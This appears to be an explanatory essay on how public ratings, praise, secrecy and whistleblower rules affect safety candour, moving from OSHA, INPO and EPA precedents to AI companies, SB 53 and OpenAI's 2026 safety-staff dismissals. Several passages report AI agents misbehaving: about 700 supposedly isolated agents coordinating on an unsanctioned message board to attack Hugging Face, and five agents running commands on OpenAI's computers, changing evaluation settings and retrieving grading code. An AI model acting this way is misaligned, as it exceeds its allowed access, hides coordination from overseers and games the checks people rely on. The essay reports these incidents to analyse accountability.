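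That cutoff created a natural experiment. A plant with $39,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $41,000, but only the second gets a press release. OSHA hadn't announced the cutoffs, so companies had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to just below them. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this experiment to study how the press releases affected other workplaces nearby.

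According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), an OSHA press release about one workplace led to 73% fewer violations at others in the same sector within about three miles that OSHA had not named. An earlier draft, Johnson (2017), reports a fall of 1.7 violations per workplace, which implies a drop from about 2.3 to 0.6. The effect weakened with distance, to a reduction of about 36% within 10 km and 30% within 50 km, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

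Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does. The paper's 2017 draft gave a conservative figure of 40, so the number depends heavily on the method. Even 40 is a lot for an agency that can inspect only a tiny fraction of workplaces each year.

Concealment is also unlikely to explain the result. OSHA's inspectors found the violations themselves, so companies could not have produced the fall by keeping less honest injury logs. Accidents serious enough to trigger an inspection also fell, and deaths are hard to hide. But the study did not measure candour, and a manager who fears a press release may fix the guardrails and also pressure workers not to call OSHA.

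Nearby workplaces improved only where unions were strong. Johnson measured union strength by the share of workers in each county who belonged to a union and by whether the state had a "right-to-work" law, which weakens unions. The pattern is probably because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions only if they already have some bargaining power. Many AI researchers could easily find another job, which may give them similar leverage without a union.

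### Grades for polluters

Ratings meant for investors also seem to affect the companies that are rated poorly. KLD, a research firm, rated large companies on their environmental records so that investors could avoid the irresponsible ones. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor ratings later improved more than other companies. Most of the difference came from companies in highly regulated industries and from those with cheap ways to improve.

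This is weaker evidence than Johnson's, because KLD did not assign poor ratings at random. A company with unusually high emissions one year will probably have lower emissions the next, regardless of its rating. Still, Sharkey and Bromley (2015) found that companies often had lower emissions when KLD rated more of their peers, which is similar to the effect on workplaces that OSHA did not name.

KLD's criticism was also more informative than its praise. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel compared the ratings with what companies did later. Companies with more "concerns" went on to have slightly more pollution and more violations. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict either.

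### Honouring the safest workplaces

Since 1982, OSHA has also honoured exemplary workplaces through its Voluntary Protection Programs. To qualify, a workplace needs injury rates below its industry's average. OSHA later banned outcome-based bonuses in the programs. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) examined how the programs worked as they grew from 1,039 sites in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008.

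Between January 2003 and August 2008, 32 workers died at 30 of the honoured sites. OSHA let 17 of the 30 stay in the programme until their next scheduled review. One of the 17 had three separate fatal accidents. Another stayed in Star, the top tier, after inspectors cited it for seven serious violations related to a death and for discrepancies in its injury log.

The programme's evidence of success was that its members reported injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages. But low rates were a condition of entry, so members would have had them even if membership had no effect. The rates were also unreliable. GAO compared the rates sites reported with those OSHA noted on its visits and found discrepancies at 35% of the sampled sites that had data. One site reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements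 to press workers not to report injuries.

Honoured sites were probably safer than average, despite the 32 deaths. By GAO's figures, the programme covered about 520,000 workers in 2003 and 885,000 in 2008, so the death rate was very roughly one per 100,000 workers a year, compared with around four for all American workers. Some of that gap reflects the kinds of industry that join, and safer workplaces find it easier to qualify. Nobody has shown that the honour itself made sites safer. OSHA commissioned a study from Gallup, but only 34% of sites completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and GAO judged the findings unreliable.

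OSHA had its own incentive not to examine sites too closely, because headquarters gave each region a target for approving new sites and expelling one would have worked against that target. The regional targets totalled 279 new sites in 2008. After GAO's review, the U.S. Department of Labor said OSHA would address the problems.

The evidence for shaming is much stronger than the evidence for praise, at least for whole companies, partly because researchers have tested shaming better. Johnson could compare two similar groups on either side of OSHA's cutoff, while the Voluntary Protection Programs admitted only workplaces that already looked safe. A fair test of praise would need something like a lottery among qualified applicants, and nobody seems to have run one.

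Another, more basic difference is that OSHA's inspectors had to find violations before they could shame anyone, while a workplace could earn its honour partly with figures it supplied itself. Praise would probably work better if the people giving it did more of the checking.

### Ranked in private

The American nuclear industry checks its members thoroughly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) but keeps the results from the public. It founded INPO in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how this self-regulation helped transform safety at American plants. The title refers to the danger that a serious accident at one company's reactor could ruin all the other companies.

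INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each site every two years. Some are permanent inspectors and others work at rival plants. They spend two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks on site and another week or two on the report. INPO then grades the site from 1 (the best) to 5. Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, and 10% to 15% had a 3 or 4.

Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, in front of everyone at the conference, INPO named and congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award. Claims Journal (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of one large utility, as saying he was always clear about what was going on at his nuclear station but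 less clear about some of his coal plants.

The grades also affect insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer can read INPO's reports and charges top-rated sites less. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that if a utility ignores a serious problem, INPO can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. Suspension would make insurance hard to get, and INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

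Peer pressure could still be slow to work. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where they had found staff asleep at work. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to shut down. An INPO panel then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs in 1988.

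According to INPO, a typical plant in the early 1980s produced 63% of its maximum output and had six automatic shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. It is hard to know how much of this improvement INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility has belonged since the beginning, so there is no comparison group. The NRC was regulating the same plants throughout, and utilities also had a financial reason to improve, because a reactor earns more when it runs more of the time. INPO's visits did not prevent the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

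Secrecy probably helps INPO get honest answers. A plant manager can admit a weakness to the inspectors without making it public, and INPO removes the site's name before sharing the lesson with other plants. But people who live near a plant rated 4 can't find out. They have to trust the other chief executives to deal with the problem, and the NRC to do so if they don't.

Industry schemes without such thorough checks have done worse. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, the chemical industry launched Responsible Care, a programme whose members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved more slowly than chemical companies that had not joined.

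Like nuclear utilities, frontier AI developers may depend on each other's safety, since a disaster at one could bring harsh regulation for all. But AI companies compete for the same customers, which electric utilities mostly didn't when they founded INPO. An engineer on loan from a rival would learn a great deal from two weeks inside a company's training team. AI companies also don't need a mutual insurer's approval to operate, so advice from a similar body would lack much of the threat behind INPO's.

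### The AI Safety Index

AI companies get their grades in public instead, from outsiders who can see very little. The best-known grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It published the fourth edition in July 2026, and the process works like this:

1. Staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. Most of it comes from public documents.
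2. They send each company a survey about matters it may not have published, such as its whistleblowing policy.
3. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the areas they know. They choose for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves.
4. The institute converts the letters to numbers, averages the experts' grades in each area, and then averages the six areas.

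| Company | Winter 2025 | July 2026 | Score (out of 4.3) | Information sharing, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | D- |

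Over a longer period, the leading companies' grades have risen. In the first edition, published in December 2024, Anthropic received a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, and Meta an F. OpenAI's grade later rose to a C+, then fell back in July.

Small movements between grades mean very little. A C+ starts at 2.3 and a D+ at 1.3, so OpenAI missed its old grade by 0.02 and Meta reached its new one by 0.02. If all seven experts grade an area, one of them changing a C to a C+ adds about 0.007 to the overall score, so three such changes would have kept OpenAI at its old grade. The institute also added two indicators in this edition, one on how companies respond to safety incidents and one on military use, so the assessment was not quite the same as before.

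A few indicators reflect the institute's strong views about AI. Companies get credit for endorsing a statement the institute organised in October 2025 against developing superintelligence, and for answering the index's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, and the outside experts can ignore them, but a company could reasonably object that neither action makes its models safer.

A bigger limitation is that nobody checks most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. Its experts mostly read what a company such as Anthropic chose to write, whereas INPO inspectors can enter a nuclear plant's control room. The Institute also acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture.

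### Did the grades change anything?

A company that rises in the index may have been responding to something other than the index. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks before the July edition, including Meta, which moved from sixth place to fourth. But legal deadlines were also approaching in the European Union and some American states, which gave the companies facing them a good reason to write better frameworks even without the index.

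However, the institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, even while it was monitoring them. Some now promise to pause only if competitors do. Companies may worry less about the embarrassment of a poor grade than about falling behind a rival, which could cost them billions.

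A company can also stop cooperating. Five of the nine companies answered the July survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell to an F. It might have done badly even if it had answered, but the reviewers now have less information about a company they consider among the worst.

Nine companies and four editions are too few for any statistical test to separate the effect of the grades from other influences. The most persuasive evidence would be a company meeting a criterion in the index that no law required it to meet and that it had earlier refused to meet. The publication of whistleblowing policies may be an example, but another campaign was calling for it at the same time.

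Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index offers better evidence, because it measures only disclosure. Its researchers score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals where its training data came from. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the 2024 edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports about themselves, and the companies disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. These new disclosures could account for most of the 21-point rise, though the two editions covered different sets of companies.

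Here the rating did bring out new information, because companies supplied it as part of being scored. But the average score had fallen to 40 by the 2025 edition. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, so some of the fall comes from a harder test and a different group of companies. Even so, companies seem willing to answer questions to get a good score without becoming routinely open.

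The transparency index is also a poor measure of safety, because a company could earn a point by disclosing that its model had failed a test. This is an advantage for anyone interested in candour, since companies can score well even when they disclose bad results.

### The penalty for candour

Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes deceives users. Publishing the result would cost it $50 million in lost contracts. If it kept quiet and the result leaked, the scandal would cost it $200 million. A company that cares only about money would publish if it thought the chance of a leak was above 25%.

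In theory, a company should not benefit from silence, even when leaks are unlikely. If customers assumed the worst about every company that published nothing, the company with the least bad results would publish them to stand out. The next best would then do the same, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. Economists call this unravelling. It works only if outsiders know that the company has something to disclose, and with AI they often don't. A company that never tested for deception can truthfully say that it has no evidence of it.

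A rating can help by making it more expensive for companies to withhold information. If a poor transparency grade costs the company $20 million in business, publishing becomes cheaper than withholding once the chance of a leak exceeds 15%. The AI Safety Index penalises withholding to some extent by giving companies very low grades for publishing no framework.

But a company can also lower its score on the index by disclosing an incident. If it published a detailed account of an embarrassing incident, the experts might raise its grade for information sharing from B- to B, adding 0.05 to its overall score, but lower its grade for current harms by a full letter, subtracting 0.17. The company would have scored higher by saying nothing, provided that nobody else reported the incident.

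OpenAI had something much worse to report than an embarrassing test result after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated from one another were using an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). The index's July grades could not reflect any of this because the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

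OpenAI could hardly have kept that break-in secret, since the victim was another company. Its disclosure of another incident is a better sign of candour, because outsiders would have had much more trouble discovering that one. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of how five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

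In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The state is suing over the attack, not the disclosures, but lawyers at other AI companies have probably noticed that a detailed public account of an incident is useful to anyone who wants to sue.

Anthropic faced milder criticism. It published a report arguing that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (roughly, from pursuing goals their developers didn't intend). METR reviewed this argument in October. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

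Critics can easily use that quotation against Anthropic, but they can't write the same sentence about a rival that has published no such report. A reader who ranked the two companies by counting critical headlines would get the order wrong, much as a head office would if it ranked Edmondson's hospital wards by counting error reports.

### When regulators reward a confession

Regulators, unlike journalists, can reduce the penalty for disclosing a violation. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces or waives some penalties for companies that discover their own violations, report them promptly and fix them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) asked whether companies that reported their own violations were actually policing themselves or only seeking goodwill.

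One study found that regulators shifted enforcement away from facilities that had reported their own violations. Those facilities went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. It would have been a mistake if companies were confessing to small violations to distract attention from large ones. The improvement in environmental performance is the more useful finding, because fewer inspections could by themselves lead to fewer recorded violations.

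The study doesn't show that self-reporting made anyone safer, because companies that already planned to clean up may have been more willing to report themselves. Self-reporting is still a useful sign for a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, even if it didn't cause the improvement. The companies had also committed to policing themselves regularly, which goes further than publishing one bad result. Self-reporting could stop being a useful sign if every company learned that admitting one small problem would keep inspectors away.

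AI regulators could likewise fine a company less for reporting an incident quickly than for hiding it. Like the agency's waiver, this would not protect the company from customers' reactions, press coverage or private lawsuits.

### Should outsiders praise disclosure?

Many people inside an AI company, including its lawyers and press office, can veto a publication. An employee who wants to publish a bad result has to persuade them that it won't be a disaster. If the last company to publish one received only criticism, that employee will probably lose the argument. Praise from researchers or regulators gives the employee a favourable example to cite. It might also lead other companies to see publishing such results as normal, although awards can suggest the opposite, as in the school attendance experiment.

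Praise is also easy to exploit. A company can win praise for disclosing a harmless flaw while staying silent about a serious one. It can then use that praise in its advertising or show it to legislators as proof that it needs no regulation. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements by leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or approach to legislation. KLD's "strengths" and OSHA's honoured workplaces also suggest that outsiders are not very good at judging who deserves praise.

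Outsiders could avoid some of this by praising a particular disclosure instead of the company. The compliment "Anthropic was right to let METR review its report" holds whether or not Anthropic's models are safe. An index could do something similar by publishing separate grades for candour and safety without averaging them. A company that admitted to a bad incident would then rightly score well for candour and badly for safety.

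It also makes sense to give more credit to disclosures that could hurt the company. A company's report that agents broke into its own computers is more convincing than a report that every test came out well. An alarming disclosure may still be good marketing, though, because a company might exaggerate a model's dangers to make the model sound powerful.

Praise is most reliable when it comes from someone who has seen what the company left out. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its risk report, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

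## What have AI companies and lawmakers tried, and has reporting changed?

METR could judge what Anthropic had left out of its risk report only because Anthropic gave it access. Employees see far more than a visiting evaluator does, so much depends on what AI companies let their staff say, and to whom. Most of the current rules on this date from 2024 or later, and a scandal at OpenAI prompted several of them.

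### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns inside AI companies, reports an estimate that these agreements bound more than 500 former employees for life.

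Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign the agreement, which put about $2 million at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth. In the model of the reporter's choice, such an agreement turns a small chance of retaliation into a near certainty. If speaking publicly had a 20% chance of changing anything, a person would have to value that change at more than $10 million to justify losing $2 million. Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of very capable AI, and that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over publication.

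After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, unless the promise was mutual. The company said it had never taken back vested equity. But the threat of losing equity can keep people quiet for years, even if the company never carries it out.

Similar agreements still bind people elsewhere. According to a British MP cited by the Future of Life Institute, Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks an order not to disparage Meta. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. Anthropic publicly gave up using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in July 2024.

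In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies not to use confidentiality or exit agreements to suppress criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of what they had seen. That criticism was fair, though people who say their contracts stop them from speaking can't be expected to give many examples.

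OpenAI had another dispute that spring, over the line between raising a concern and leaking. It had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, for allegedly leaking information. *OpenAI #8*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Aschenbrenner's account that the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing a sensitive detail. OpenAI had almost the same dispute with three other researchers in 2026.

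### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise their staff

OpenAI was the first frontier AI developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. It replaced the three-page policy with a 13-page version in January 2026.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company. It separates misconduct, such as fraud or breaking company rules, from "AI Safety Concerns", which include any good-faith worry that a model could harm customers or other people. Nobody has to show that the company broke a law, so the policy goes some way towards meeting the complaint in the open letter. A safety concern takes this route:

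1. The employee raises it in the ordinary course of work, for example while colleagues are planning a launch.
2. If that fails, or feels too uncomfortable, the employee can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a hotline that lets the team exchange messages with an anonymous reporter.
3. Compliance and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information.
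4. Compliance either closes the matter or passes it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's safety committee.

The third step can leave a reported problem unfixed. Suppose an engineer reports that the tests of a new model are too short. If the responsible executive knew all the facts and shortened the tests anyway, Compliance can close the case under OpenAI's policy even though the tests are still too short.

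OpenAI also promises more to people who report misconduct than to those who raise safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days, but it sets neither deadline for safety concerns.

OpenAI's policy forbids dismissal, demotion, isolation and other retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith. Staff can also go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling OpenAI first. But the policy lists no similar right to speak to outside researchers or evaluators such as METR, and it protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances in the EU. It also counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct. OpenAI could therefore treat it as a leak if an employee consulted an outside expert to raise a safety concern.

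AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI developer. AIWI had sent OpenAI criticisms of the 2024 version, and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it heard from AIWI. The new version still offers no appeal and doesn't make clear how independent Compliance is from executives and the legal department. It is also doubtful whether employees could enforce its promises in court, since most American technology companies reserve the right to dismiss people without giving a reason.

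Anthropic's published policy is much narrower. It covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Other concerns fall under policies that Anthropic had not published. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes a system open to employees and board members, and apparently also to research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models. They can report anonymously through software from an outside company, NAVEX.

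The reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president, which avoids the obvious conflict of interest. A more likely conflict remains, because the officer is responsible for applying the scaling policy. An employee who thinks the company has misapplied it will often be criticising the officer's judgement, even if the report never mentions the officer by name.

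Anthropic promises to monitor its compliance with its own reporting policy, including through external reviews, and AIWI says no other frontier developer had publicly promised this. AIWI also credits Anthropic with publishing the policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator, which is slightly generous because a California law requiring anonymous reporting channels was due to take effect two weeks later.

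### Scoring the policies

Before either of these documents appeared, the Future of Life Institute scored eight companies' whistleblowing policies out of 10. These are its averages for the five Western companies:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and coverage | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Investigating reports | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
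| Checking that the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rules specific to AI safety | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

The leading companies do well at promising protection but badly at showing what happens after somebody reports. All eight scored zero for offering an appeal, training staff, measuring results, and monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation ends. OpenAI's revised policy says only that the company may check on people 30 to 45 days after certain kinds of case close, which would miss retaliation by a manager who waits two months.

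Google scored highest overall but got only 2 out of 10 for making its policy accessible. The institute must have relied partly on what companies told it, so the scores are a rather uncertain guide to policies that outsiders can't read.

In January 2026, AIWI listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as companies that had not yet published their policies, although some had released fragments. The institute rated Meta more favourably, giving it 8 for accessibility. The two organisations probably disagree about how much a company has to release before its policy counts as published.

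### California's SB 53

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in California on 1 January 2026. It bars frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their manager or a colleague with the power to fix the problem. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk".

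The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter. OpenAI's policy provides the channel, but AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates, quarterly reports or yearly notice of employees' rights. OpenAI may do all three anyway, but its staff can't tell from the policy.

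An employee who sues has to show that the report contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished them anyway. This burden of proof helps employees considerably, because the company usually holds most of the evidence about its motives.

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it protects few people. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. For example, an engineer who works on making a chatbot faster might notice that the latest model has become much harder to monitor. SB 53 probably would not protect the engineer for reporting this, because the engineer is not responsible for catastrophic risk. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the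 safeguards that critics had wanted.

California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports lawbreaking, so the gap is mostly in protection for reporting dangers that break no law, which were the subject of the 2024 letter. The Act covers some of these dangers, but only for safety staff, who must judge before reporting whether a court would consider the danger specific and substantial enough. The mechanic deciding whether to report a loose panel faced much the same problem. Encouragingly, OpenAI has not restricted its anonymous hotline to employees the Act covers.

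### Europe and Congress

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people than SB 53, covering contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders as well as staff. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

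In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool that lets people report breaches of the EU's AI Act and answer questions anonymously. The EU Whistleblower Directive didn't cover reports about the Act until 2 August 2026, so for eight months some people who used the tool might have lacked clear protection.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects reports about breaches of EU law. OpenAI applies its European terms only in member states where it has at least 50 employees. An engineer in San Francisco can report a concern to EU officials but probably can't rely on a European court to protect their job. The EU's voluntary code of practice for AI developers gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as reminding workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and publishing it online.

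A gap in American federal law pushes people to report outside their company. The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty* (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who tells only their boss that the company is misleading investors has to rely on other laws for protection.

The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors in every state. It would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. A worker who won a case could get their job back with double back pay. The bill would also fix the biggest gap in SB 53, under which protection depends on a person's job description.

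Reporting inside the company does seem riskier, probably because employers mostly punish the whistleblowers they know about. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had first gone to their employer, as had 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. If both percentages applied to a hypothetical group of 100 whistleblowers, 20 of whom suffered retaliation, 19 of the 75 who reported internally would be punished (25%), compared with one of the other 25 (4%). The figures come from different groups of people, so the real difference could be larger or smaller than sixfold.

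### Trade secrets

Companies worry that stronger protection would let employees give away valuable information and call it a safety warning. OpenAI says it distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. It forbids revealing trade secrets, citing national security, except where the law protects the disclosure. The worry is reasonable because a description of how a new model works could save a competitor months of research, even if the person who leaked it was sincere.

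SB 53 largely avoids the problem by protecting only reports to officials and people inside the company. A 2016 federal law similarly lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

These arrangements suit employees who already know that something is wrong. But most early warnings are ambiguous, and a researcher who has found an odd result usually wants to ask another expert about it. The best expert may work at a rival company or an outside nonprofit. AIWI runs a service for this called Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. It could be very useful to the employee in the model who thought there was a 50% chance of being mistaken, but it is less useful when the confidential detail is what makes the result alarming.

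### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's investigation, and was trying to get several AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

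OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, which it did not link to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In a public statement quoted by ABC News (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not specify what each person had done.

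The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their own account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after the news broke. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to the letter, the company was still inventing its rules for the investigation while Korbak was trying to follow them. Balesni was in touch with board members and senior executives about the cross-company work, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

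Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason in her case was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the executive had granted this access for recruiting, and when Wang no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When Wang opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

Wang promptly admitted her own mistake to someone who could act on it, as reporting schemes are meant to encourage, and OpenAI then used the mistake as a reason to dismiss her. If that is the whole story, her dismissal gives other employees a strong reason to hide their mistakes. A pilot who strayed from an assigned altitude and reported it to NASA would be much better protected. But OpenAI alleges a pattern of violations and hasn't published its evidence, so the email may be only part of its case.

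More details emerged at the end of October. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from 20 House Democrats. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt used disappearing messages. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which OpenAI had also given information about the break-in.

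Disappearing messages could be serious even if every message was harmless, because a company under investigation has to preserve records. OpenAI's policy lists unapproved channels and the loss of records subject to legal holds as examples of misconduct. But many people turn on disappearing messages out of habit, so using them doesn't show that anyone revealed a secret. The three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

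Both sides could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule that managers had previously ignored, and OpenAI may have enforced it then because it disliked what they were doing. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) argues that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Similarly, OpenAI holds most of the evidence about its reasons for the firings. None of the three researchers appears to have sued, so no court has tested either account.

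A lawsuit under SB 53 might not settle the matter either, because the Act protects reports to officials and to people inside the company, and METR is neither. If METR were a government agency, Korbak's conversations with it would have had a much better claim to protection under both the Act and OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI asked Korbak to explain the company's failures to METR and decided afterwards which explanations had gone too far.

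#### What colleagues learn from it

The three researchers say the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang described the message to remaining staff as "you could be next, without being told why". This would be a chilling effect whichever account of the dismissals is true, because it depends on how colleagues interpret them. If an employee's estimate of the chance of retaliation rises from 2% to 5%, the expected cost of reporting rises by $15,000 at the model's invented values. A promise in a 13-page policy is unlikely to offset that increase.

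OpenAI may have good reasons not to discuss individuals, such as their privacy or a possible lawsuit, but it could still tell staff which conduct it now forbids. The researchers asked for this in their letter, along with clear rules for working with outside safety organisations. If the offence was using disappearing messages, employees who are not told so may suspect it was talking frankly to METR and stop doing that, when they only needed to turn off disappearing messages.

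Other departures make the company's assurances harder to believe. The Future of Life Institute noted in 2025 that resignations over safety had marked OpenAI's culture. KFGO, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Journalists are much more likely to write about a dismissed safety executive than a dismissed accountant, so these cases can't show that OpenAI dismisses critics more often than other employees, but few employees who read the news will correct for this.

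#### Evaluators with a badge

On 12 September, before the dismissals, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. An evaluator inside the company can ask questions and read documents without waiting for an employee to volunteer information, so less depends on people who are afraid to speak up.

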